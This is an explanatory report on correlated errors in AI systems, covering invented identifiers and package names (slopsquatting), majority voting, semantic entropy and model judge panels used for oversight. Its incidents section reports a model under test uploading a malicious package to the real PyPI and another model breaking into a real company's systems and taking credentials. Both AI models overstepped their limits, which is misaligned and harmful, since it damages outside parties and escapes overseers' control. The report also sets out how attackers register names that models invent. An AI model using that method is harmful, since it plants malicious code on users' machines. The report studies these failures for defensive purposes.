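Many of these look like the plausible errors described earlier. In one example, the agent tried to import "env" from a module that provides only "Env". In another, it wrote a path without the "src" folder where it belonged.

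Under the counting argument, the agent should recover once it sees the error, and it often did. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes in which they could identify what the agent had been trying to reach. In about 70% of them, the agent ran the command correctly after a median of three steps. In the other 30%, it never retried the command, and the run continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing. So a clear rejection prevents an action on the wrong target, but the task may still fail.

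Shan and colleagues found the 9,595 rejected calls by searching for commands that had failed and commands that the editor had refused. If an agent edited the wrong file and the file existed, the command succeeded and the search missed it. Their definition also requires that the call rest on a false assumption about the environment, such as that a missing file exists. The data therefore show how often agents use invalid identifiers, but not how often they use a valid one by mistake, so they aren't evidence that wrong identifiers nearly always get rejected.

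### Package names that anyone can register

An invented identifier is more likely to become real in a public registry than in a private database. Programmers install most software libraries by name from a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can ask a model for code, note which packages it makes up, and register malicious software under those names. When another user's model makes up the same name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

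The attack works only if models repeat their inventions. The baseline is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%. The study found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. For the fourth version, from November 2026, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and counted it as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it. This removed many false positives and made the rates about a fifth lower than in earlier versions.

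In 199,840 answers, the five models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented package. These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the others. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

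The models invented some names far more often than others. All five made up the same 104 names, which are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but account for 42% of the 6,363 times that a model mentioned an invented package. Those 104 names appeared 26 times each on average, compared with fewer than twice for the rest. Some difference is expected, because frequent names have more chances to appear in all five models' lists. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the repeats come from different prompts and different models.

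The shared names also lie very close to real ones. Of the 104, 54 differ from a registered package by a single character. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which every model then learns, and models may apply a naming convention too widely. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly used the package "@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node" but also asked for "@opentelemetry/auto", which doesn't exist. (Outsiders can't register that particular name, because it belongs to a group of names with an owner.)

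Two other studies differ widely on how often this happens. Churilov's definition excludes made-up names that already belonged to a package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, looked for such names in code from two open models, mostly the small Llama 3.1 8B. Their software flagged package names as invented 179 times, and in 90 of those cases the package already existed on PyPI. That 50% rate isn't reliable. When a package existed, the software judged mainly by how many maintainers it had and whether it linked to a GitHub page, neither of which shows whether the model made up the name. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 were for six names that closely resemble well-known projects, such as "pil" for the image library Pillow. "import PIL" is a correct use of Pillow, whereas "pip install pil" asks for a different package, and the count doesn't separate the two. In addition, about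 a third of the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes.

By contrast, *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) reports no imports of nonexistent packages in 1,134 programs, after allowing for libraries whose import name differs from the package name. Six models each wrote 189 of the programs, for ordinary tasks that use common Python libraries. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also in Churilov's study, where 5.1% of its Python answers contained an invented package. At that rate, 189 answers should have included about ten, so chance is a poor explanation for finding none. The most likely explanation is the prompts, since a task that names a familiar library leaves little room for invention. In Churilov's study too, prompts written by a language model produced invented packages at roughly twice the rate of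 real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Hillah and colleagues also checked only import statements, while Churilov included installation commands.

A second test by Hillah and colleagues used 100 prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries by name. Two of the names turned out to be on PyPI. Somebody had registered both within about six months of the test, after the models' training data ended. All six models wrote code that imported one of them, and four imported the other. The prompts supplied the names, so the models didn't invent them, but they still wrote code for libraries they could hardly have seen. A check that the package exists would have passed that code.

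### How often someone registers an invented name

Predictable names are dangerous only if somebody registers them. Churilov checked the registries about six months after collecting the answers and found that 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names now had a package. One had contained malware, which npm removed. One was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and one was empty. Churilov didn't inspect the files of the other 22, so they could be attacks, attempts by researchers to block attacks, or ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same name.

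On 30 April 2026, Churilov accidentally uploaded the list of names shared by all five models to a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. This let him test whether publishing the names attracts attackers. He compared names on the list with unpublished names that four of the five models had made up, matched for frequency and length. None of 87 published names was registered as a package, compared with 2 of 101 unpublished names. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for the published names to 2.5 points higher.

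This is only weak evidence that publication is safe. A study of this size would reliably detect an increase only if the share of registered names rose from 1% to about 10%. It is also unclear whether many attackers knew of the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of one archived copy, and of one public copy that somebody else made. An attacker wouldn't need the list, since collecting all the answers cost Churilov about $1,160.

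Attackers also seem to sometimes choose the same names as models. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware before the study, and the registries had since removed it. Many attackers imitate the names of popular packages to catch people who mistype them. They may therefore have chosen these names without help from a model, but a developer who installed one of them would have faced the same risk.

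The registries also limit the damage. PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain spellings as equivalent. Its security staff told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the PyPI names on the original list, which had more than 100. The security company Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names on the list to be open to outsiders.

Of the 1,746 invented PyPI names, 22 gained a package within about six months, or roughly 1 in 80. That rate is low, but far higher than the counting argument would suggest. PyPI has about 857,000 package names, and even if every one had exactly eight letters, a random eight-letter string would match one only about once in 240,000 tries. Attackers may not be responsible for most of the 22 registrations, because developers also like names that sound plausible.

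Suppose a company's coding agents try to install 100,000 packages a year and 4% of the names are made up. If the made-up names were random eight-letter strings, the company could expect to install an unintended package about once every 60 years. If 1% of the made-up names have since gained a package, it should expect 40 such installations a year. The second estimate is rough, because Churilov reports how many names gained a package, not how often models mention those names. Most of the 40 packages might be harmless, but the company can't dismiss the risk just because there are so many possible names.

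Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real case in which a model published the package itself. Claude Mythos 5 was being tested on breaking into a fictional company's systems, and a document in the test included instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI, which it could reach because of a configuration mistake. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The incident shows how quickly an unused name can lead to code running on other people's machines. The downloads may not have come from anyone looking for that name, since at least one of the systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to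 scan them for malware.

### A fictional company with a real website

Domain names also go to whoever registers them first, and one of the other incidents involved an invented name that was already in use. The security firm Irregular, which ran the password study, had built the test and named its fictional target company. A real company was using the same name as its website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet, and broke into its systems. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data.

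The shared name affected what the model took to be its target, but it wasn't the only cause. The test machines had internet access they shouldn't have had, and the instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic reported that in all four runs the model had recognized that the company was real and had carried on. A longer analysis that Anthropic published in September found that the model had assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the names matched, and had almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

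## Voting among repeated samples

A wrong identifier sometimes causes an error message, but a wrong answer to a question usually doesn't, so developers look for other warning signs. A common method is self-consistency, which samples the model several times and takes a vote among the answers. Developers expect this to work because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Correct reasoning should therefore lead to the same answer each time, while mistakes should lead to different ones. Developers also treat agreement as evidence. If nine out of ten samples match, they conclude that the answer is probably right.

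### How wrong answers decide a vote

Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and a developer draws five independent samples. If every wrong answer is different, two right answers are enough to win. The chance of getting at least two is

1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.66.

If every wrong answer is the same, the right answer needs three of the five votes, and its chance of winning is

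10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

Drawing more samples widens the gap. With 25 samples, the right answer wins more than 99.9% of the time if the errors are all different, but only about 15% of the time if they are identical. With 101 samples and identical errors, it wins about 2% of the time. A single answer is right 40% of the time, so the developer would have done better without voting when the errors are identical.

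Most real cases lie in between. As the number of samples grows, the model's most likely answer wins. Let p be the probability of the right answer and s the share of errors that give the most common wrong answer. The right answer then wins in the long run if

s < p / (1 − p).

The limit on s is two-thirds for a model that is right 40% of the time and one-quarter for a model that is right 20% of the time.

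Voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, and an average can hide this. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. These models were usually wrong, so a popular wrong option could often beat the right one. Voting would hurt a stronger model on fewer questions.

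### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits a job into small actions, has several agents attempt each action, and keeps the answer with the most votes. They report that voting among 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, meets the six sigma manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

The claim relies on a formula for the chance that most of n agents are wrong when each errs independently with probability p:

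P_ind = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n, for odd n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents are wrong. For 13 agents and a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not 3.4. For 11 agents it gives 5.8. The 3.4 figure also seems to be calculated, not measured. According to an appendix, the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", and the paper contains no count of the actions the system performed or the defects anyone found.

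Patel and colleagues state their assumptions openly. Assumption 1 is that errors are independent, and Assumption 2 is that each agent is right more than half the time. Assumption 3, which they call error diversity, is that the probability of all the erring agents giving the same wrong output is at most

1 / (|Y| − 1),

where |Y| is the size of the output space. For eight-digit numbers, that is about one in 100 million.

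This is a very demanding condition. The probability that two wrong samples from one model match is never below 1/(|Y| − 1), and it equals 1/(|Y| − 1) only when all the wrong outputs are equally likely. For repeated samples from one model, Assumption 3 therefore requires the errors to be perfectly evenly spread. (Different models could also meet the condition by favoring different wrong outputs.)

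The formula doesn't actually need Assumption 3, because it counts every wrong majority as a defect, whether or not the wrong answers match. It does need independence, and Patel and colleagues report that their agents' errors weren't independent. The correlation between errors was 0.42 at first and 0.18 when they varied the temperature. With agents from different model families, it was about 0.08. Their Theorem 4 gives a bound for a correlation of ρ:

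P ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p.

The proof imagines that on a share ρ of the actions, the agents are all right or all wrong together, and that on the rest they err independently. With ρ = 0.08, p = 0.05 and 13 agents, the bound is

0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004,

or about 4,000 defects per million. That is nearly 1,200 times the reported 3.4. Almost all of it comes from the term ρ × p, which doesn't depend on the number of agents. Five agents would have a bound of about 5,100 per million, and no number of agents could bring it below 4,000. This would still be about 12 times better than a single agent's 50,000, but Patel and colleagues report an improvement of 14,700 times.

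They conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. At that level, the agents would nearly always be right or wrong together, so many agents would fail about as often as one. The mistake is in the algebra. Setting the bound equal to 3.4 per million and solving for ρ gives

ρ_max = (0.0000034 − P_ind) / (p − P_ind),

which is about 0.00005 for 13 agents. The paper's version has p − 0.0000034 on top, so it gives 1 − ρ_max, the share of actions on which the agents must be independent. Patel and colleagues also state the 0.99 figure for 11 agents, which miss the target even when their errors are fully independent. With 11 agents, no positive correlation is tolerable under this bound.

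Theorem 4 isn't a true upper bound either, because the proof covers only one pattern of correlation. Other patterns with the same ρ can give more defects or fewer. For example, some actions may be harder than others, so that the error rate varies smoothly between actions (following a beta distribution). With the same average and correlation, 13 agents would then produce about 1,900 defects per million. That is half the first figure, but still hundreds of times the target.

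The system saves money by starting with five samples and drawing more only when their answers differ too much. If all five give the same wrong answer, the system stops without catching the error. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that every agent shares, but their headline figure leaves out such errors.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting with a more cautious assumption about wrong answers. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The model produced one move per call, from a prompt that included the strategy, the current position and the previous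 move.

For each move, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error is the same wrong answer. If each sample is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

This formula assumes independent samples and, for voting to help, p above one half, but it doesn't require errors to scatter. If the model is wrong 0.1% of the time and k is 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole run fails about 0.1% of the time. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the run succeeds only about a third of the time with k = 3, but about 99% of the time with k = 4. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps long tasks practical.

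Using GPT-4.1-mini and k = 3, MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error. In an earlier test, the researchers had run the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it never got the same move wrong twice, which suggested the errors were close to independent. If they were independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened more often.

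Some moves were much harder for the model than others, for no obvious reason, and the formula has to hold for each move separately. If the model were right only 40% of the time on one move and made the same mistake the other 60%, the right answer would win the vote only 23% of the time with k = 3, and less often with a larger k. One such move would probably ruin the run, even if the average error rate were tiny.

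Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by counting votes only from responses that were correctly formatted and no longer than 750 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding long or misformatted responses reduced the number of moves where both votes were wrong.

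The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The paper prints two of the wrong answers. In both, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. One answer then wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and the other wrote it at the end. MAKER required an exact match on both the move and the new position, so it counted them as different candidates. If the model had always written the new position the same way, the votes for this mistake would have gone to one stronger candidate instead of being split. The right answer won, and extra samples drawn afterwards increased its lead.

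The million-step result shows that voting can work extremely well when a model is reliable on every step. The puzzle made this easier to achieve and check because the moves were all of the same kind and the researchers supplied the strategy. They also knew the right answer to each move, so they could measure the error rate in advance. Most work that developers want to give agents has none of these advantages.

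### Voting on whether to accept an answer

Voting can also decide whether a single answer is good enough. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol present a method called repeated checking with regeneration. A model writes an answer, and n separate calls to a checking model vote on it. If at least k approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it generates a new answer and holds another vote. The method can work even if wrong answers are more common than right ones and resemble each other, as long as the checkers approve wrong answers less often.

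Let b be the share of generated answers that are bad. Let P_bad and P_good be the probabilities that a bad and a good answer collect at least k approvals. The share of released answers that are bad is then

b × P_bad / (b × P_bad + (1 − b) × P_good).

Watts and Sokol estimated this share in two ways. The simpler estimate uses one approval rate for all bad answers. The more careful one uses a separate rate for each answer in a test sample, because the checkers may approve some bad answers much more often than others.

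Two tests used six checkers. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from someone trying to extract it.

| | Math problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted with checking, one approval rate for all bad answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
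| Predicted with checking, separate approval rates | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured with checking | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The predictions were reasonably good. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the predictions match three. At four, the simpler formula would predict less than 4% for the math problem. In the original version of the method, Watts and Sokol (2024) counted disapprovals instead and rejected an answer at four, which means that three approvals were enough.)

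Watts and Sokol extrapolate from these tests to a failure rate of one in a trillion. With the simpler estimate, reaching that rate costs 50 times as much as an unchecked answer for the math problem and 41 times as much for the password. With separate approval rates, it costs 109 and 160 times as much, so even modest differences between bad answers greatly increase the cost.

The extrapolation also requires the answer with the highest approval rate to be safe. Suppose that 78% of a model's answers are good, and each checker approves them 90% of the time. Another 21% are obviously bad and are approved 20% of the time, and the last 1% are bad but so persuasive that they are approved 95% of the time. If every checker has to approve an answer before it is released, the persuasive bad answers make up about 1.7% of released answers with six checkers, 16% with 50, and 74% with 100. The share rises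 because each added checker favors the answers with the highest approval rate. A more lenient threshold prevents this increase, but it can't get the share below about 1.3%, however many checkers vote.

Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is huge. It held in their tests, which used 100 sampled answers for the math problem and 50 for the password. A persuasive bad answer that occurs once in a thousand samples would probably not appear in tests that small, so the results provide very little support for a failure rate of one in a trillion.

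### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Many systems use agreement to decide which answers need a second look. For a multiple-choice question, they can simply count matching answers. For free text, they need a way to recognize that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, does this by grouping the samples by meaning. If a share q of the samples falls in each group, the entropy is

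−Σ q ln q, summed over the groups.

Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with all different meanings have an entropy of about 2.3. A high value suggests that the answer is a guess. The method is meant to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0, the same as when it gives the right answer every time.

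*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. The paper measures how well several methods tell wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors.

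The second score is partly due to the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, so a method that looks for disagreement will almost certainly miss it. Methods that don't rely on disagreement also did worse, which is more informative. A score based on the model's own probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79, but adding a second model's activity raised the 0.79 to 0.87.

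Tan and colleagues also counted errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve. All of these models are now old, and the result covers only two sets of factual questions.

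Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 people in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each person drew 50 samples per question, using questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement among samples predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

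The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement among its samples but was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step lowered the corresponding error rate to 28%. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the model favoring certain positions, regardless of the content of the answers.

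On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested it, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. Nobody recorded the exact model versions, but Ding later repeated part of the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, at the same accuracy. A system that automatically accepted any GPQA answer with 80% agreement from GPT-4.1 would be wrong nearly half the time.

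### Reasoning makes errors agree more

Current models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how this affects errors by using Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same in both modes, whereas a reasoning model and a separate ordinary model also differ in training and often in size. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in each mode, and added four models from other families to test whether the results were more general. Each of these eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

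For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the collision index, which estimates the chance that two wrong answers match. The average index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The table also gives the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right.

| Problems | Collision index, 8B (off → on) | Collision index, 32B (off → on) | Mostly wrong, 8B (off → on) | Mostly wrong, 32B (off → on) |
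|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (math) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME (math competition) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC (math competition) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

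Even without reasoning, the errors were far from evenly spread. On AIME, evenly spread wrong answers would match in about 1 in 1,000 pairs, but the 8B model's wrong answers matched 14% of the time without reasoning and 26% with it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has three wrong options per question, evenly spread wrong answers would match about 33% of the time.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which could have distorted the comparison. A more accurate model gives two or more wrong answers on fewer problems, and those problems tend to be harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the calculation using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.12. Six of the original ten differences were clearly above zero, but many of the individual differences are uncertain because they involve few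 problems, so the evidence comes mainly from their consistent direction. Althoubi also found that, with reasoning, the models gave between 43% and 65% as many distinct answers on the math problems as they did without it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is right more often will give fewer different answers anyway.

These results don't contradict Hägele and colleagues' finding that models become less consistent the longer they reason, because they also counted switching between right and wrong answers as inconsistency. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and counted only matches between wrong answers.

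If wrong answers agree more, voting should help less. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single answer raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning set-ups and 3.5 for the other four. This difference does not strongly support the prediction, because the reasoning set-ups had far fewer errors to correct and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

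Althoubi attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel. Reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to agree, but it also leaves fewer problems on which most samples are wrong, and agreement among wrong answers can change the result only on those. In the Qwen3 comparisons, the average share of these problems fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning.

On problems where only a minority of samples were right, voting still found the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without it. A lower rate with reasoning is what one would expect if more concentrated errors make voting less effective, but the difference could be due to chance because the reasoning models had so few of these problems.

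Giving more weight to confident answers did not significantly improve on an ordinary majority vote in any of Althoubi's 280 tests, which covered seven weighting methods on every combination of set-up and benchmark. The weighted and ordinary votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. With reasoning off, the 8B model's answers were more likely to be correct when the model gave them a higher probability, but with reasoning on they were less likely to be correct. The model may already have settled on a conclusion by the time it writes its answer, so its confidence in those last few tokens is a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound.

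A developer who measured how much a model's wrong answers vary when reasoning is off therefore can't assume they vary as much when it is on. With reasoning on, the model will probably make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its wrong answers will match each other.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Some developers also use majority votes to train models. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, a way to train a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. Samples that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

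Training a model to agree with the majority vote among its own samples can work well when its wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are all different, the most common answer among five samples will be right about two-thirds of the time. Training can therefore improve a model that is usually wrong. *TTRL* reports that trained models can even exceed the accuracy of the majority votes used to train them.

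If the errors are identical, the same model rewards the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Rewarding that answer makes it more common, so it is more likely to win the vote in the next round of training too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking answers with outside tools before rewarding them.

Other remedies rely on the votes themselves. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that majority labels can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and rewards an answer only if it passes a strict consensus test. It also penalizes some answers to steer the model away from unlikely ones. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority vote discards everything about the samples except the winning answer, which may reflect a systematic bias. A strict consensus test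 should help when a wrong answer wins by luck, but it won't stop a self-consistent error, because that error gets every vote.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mathematically separate the error in majority voting into two parts. The first comes from drawing too few samples, so that the winner may not be the model's most likely answer. The second remains even with unlimited samples, because the most likely answer is wrong. They conclude that the second part generally can't be identified without outside information. Their method, which is designed to reduce the harm from the first part, matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

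Training that directly rewards agreement among a model's samples also weakens agreement as evidence of correctness. Suppose the samples agree 60% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. The model may have learned to solve the problems, or it may have learned to repeat its most common mistakes, since either would increase the reward. To find out which, a developer would need to test the model on questions with known answers.

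## Checks by other models

Repeated samples from one model can all miss the same errors, so developers often use a different model to check its answers. A second model reviews each answer, or a panel of models votes on it, and the models often come from different developers. The argument is that models with different training data and designs will make different mistakes, so one will catch what another gets wrong. If all the models accept an answer, people treat it as verified. Many proposals for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, rely on the same argument.

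### The arithmetic of shared errors

False agreement occurs when two models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

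This follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two models. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If every claim that fools the checker also fools the other model, both accept 5%, ten times as many. (The correlation is then 0.69, not 1, because the model with more errors makes some of them alone.)

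Correlation matters most when the models are accurate. If two models each accept 1% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, which is typical of the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, then 0.27% of false claims get past both models. Multiplying the two error rates gives 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 27.

For a panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

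n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much by chance as the panel's does. Nine judges have 9/(1 + 8ρ) effective votes, where ρ is the correlation between their votes, so they have two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, no panel can have more than about 2.3 effective votes, however many judges it has. The formula doesn't give the panel's accuracy, since nine excellent judges may have only two effective votes and still nearly always be right.

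### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the 60% agreement on wrong answers on a leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so wrong answers spread evenly across them would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Their wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for an even spread.

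Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right. They also found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

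The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they err together. Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

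On the main test, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Two other sets of language questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. A fourth test, in which the judges picked the better of two replies, had a correlation of 0.44 and gave 1.99 effective votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label, which would happen in about one case in 256 if each judge picked at random between the two wrong labels. Those 29 cases made up 9.1% of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts. Kohli estimates that if the judges were independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

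Pairs of models from the same developer had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. These models are no longer current, but given the finding that better models share more errors, there is little reason to expect their successors' errors to be more independent.

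Different agents may also tend to act wrongly in the same situations. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which 14 competent systems made most of their errors in the same 141 situations.

### Panels in law and medicine

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. As in Kohli's tests, a majority vote did about as well as the best single model or worse.

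| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (main test) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences (second source) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, and their vote on the main test was right about 94% of the time. All but one of the more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated results. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one test but worse than a plain vote on another.

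The vote on Colombian law beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model. A developer can choose the best model only after testing the candidates on questions with known answers. Without such a test, a vote may be better than picking a model at random.

On the law questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This can't be compared directly with the one-in-three chance that two evenly spread wrong answers match. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, evenly spread answers would give a higher figure. With two failing models, it would be 67%, because each chosen option has half of the wrong answers even when the models disagree. The models agreed more than that, but the paper doesn't report a chance figure.

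In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four panels of three models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. All three models in a panel chose the same wrong option, which the paper calls a synchronized failure, on an average of 5.9% of questions when they had no reference material and 6.5% when they had text retrieved from a radiology reference site.

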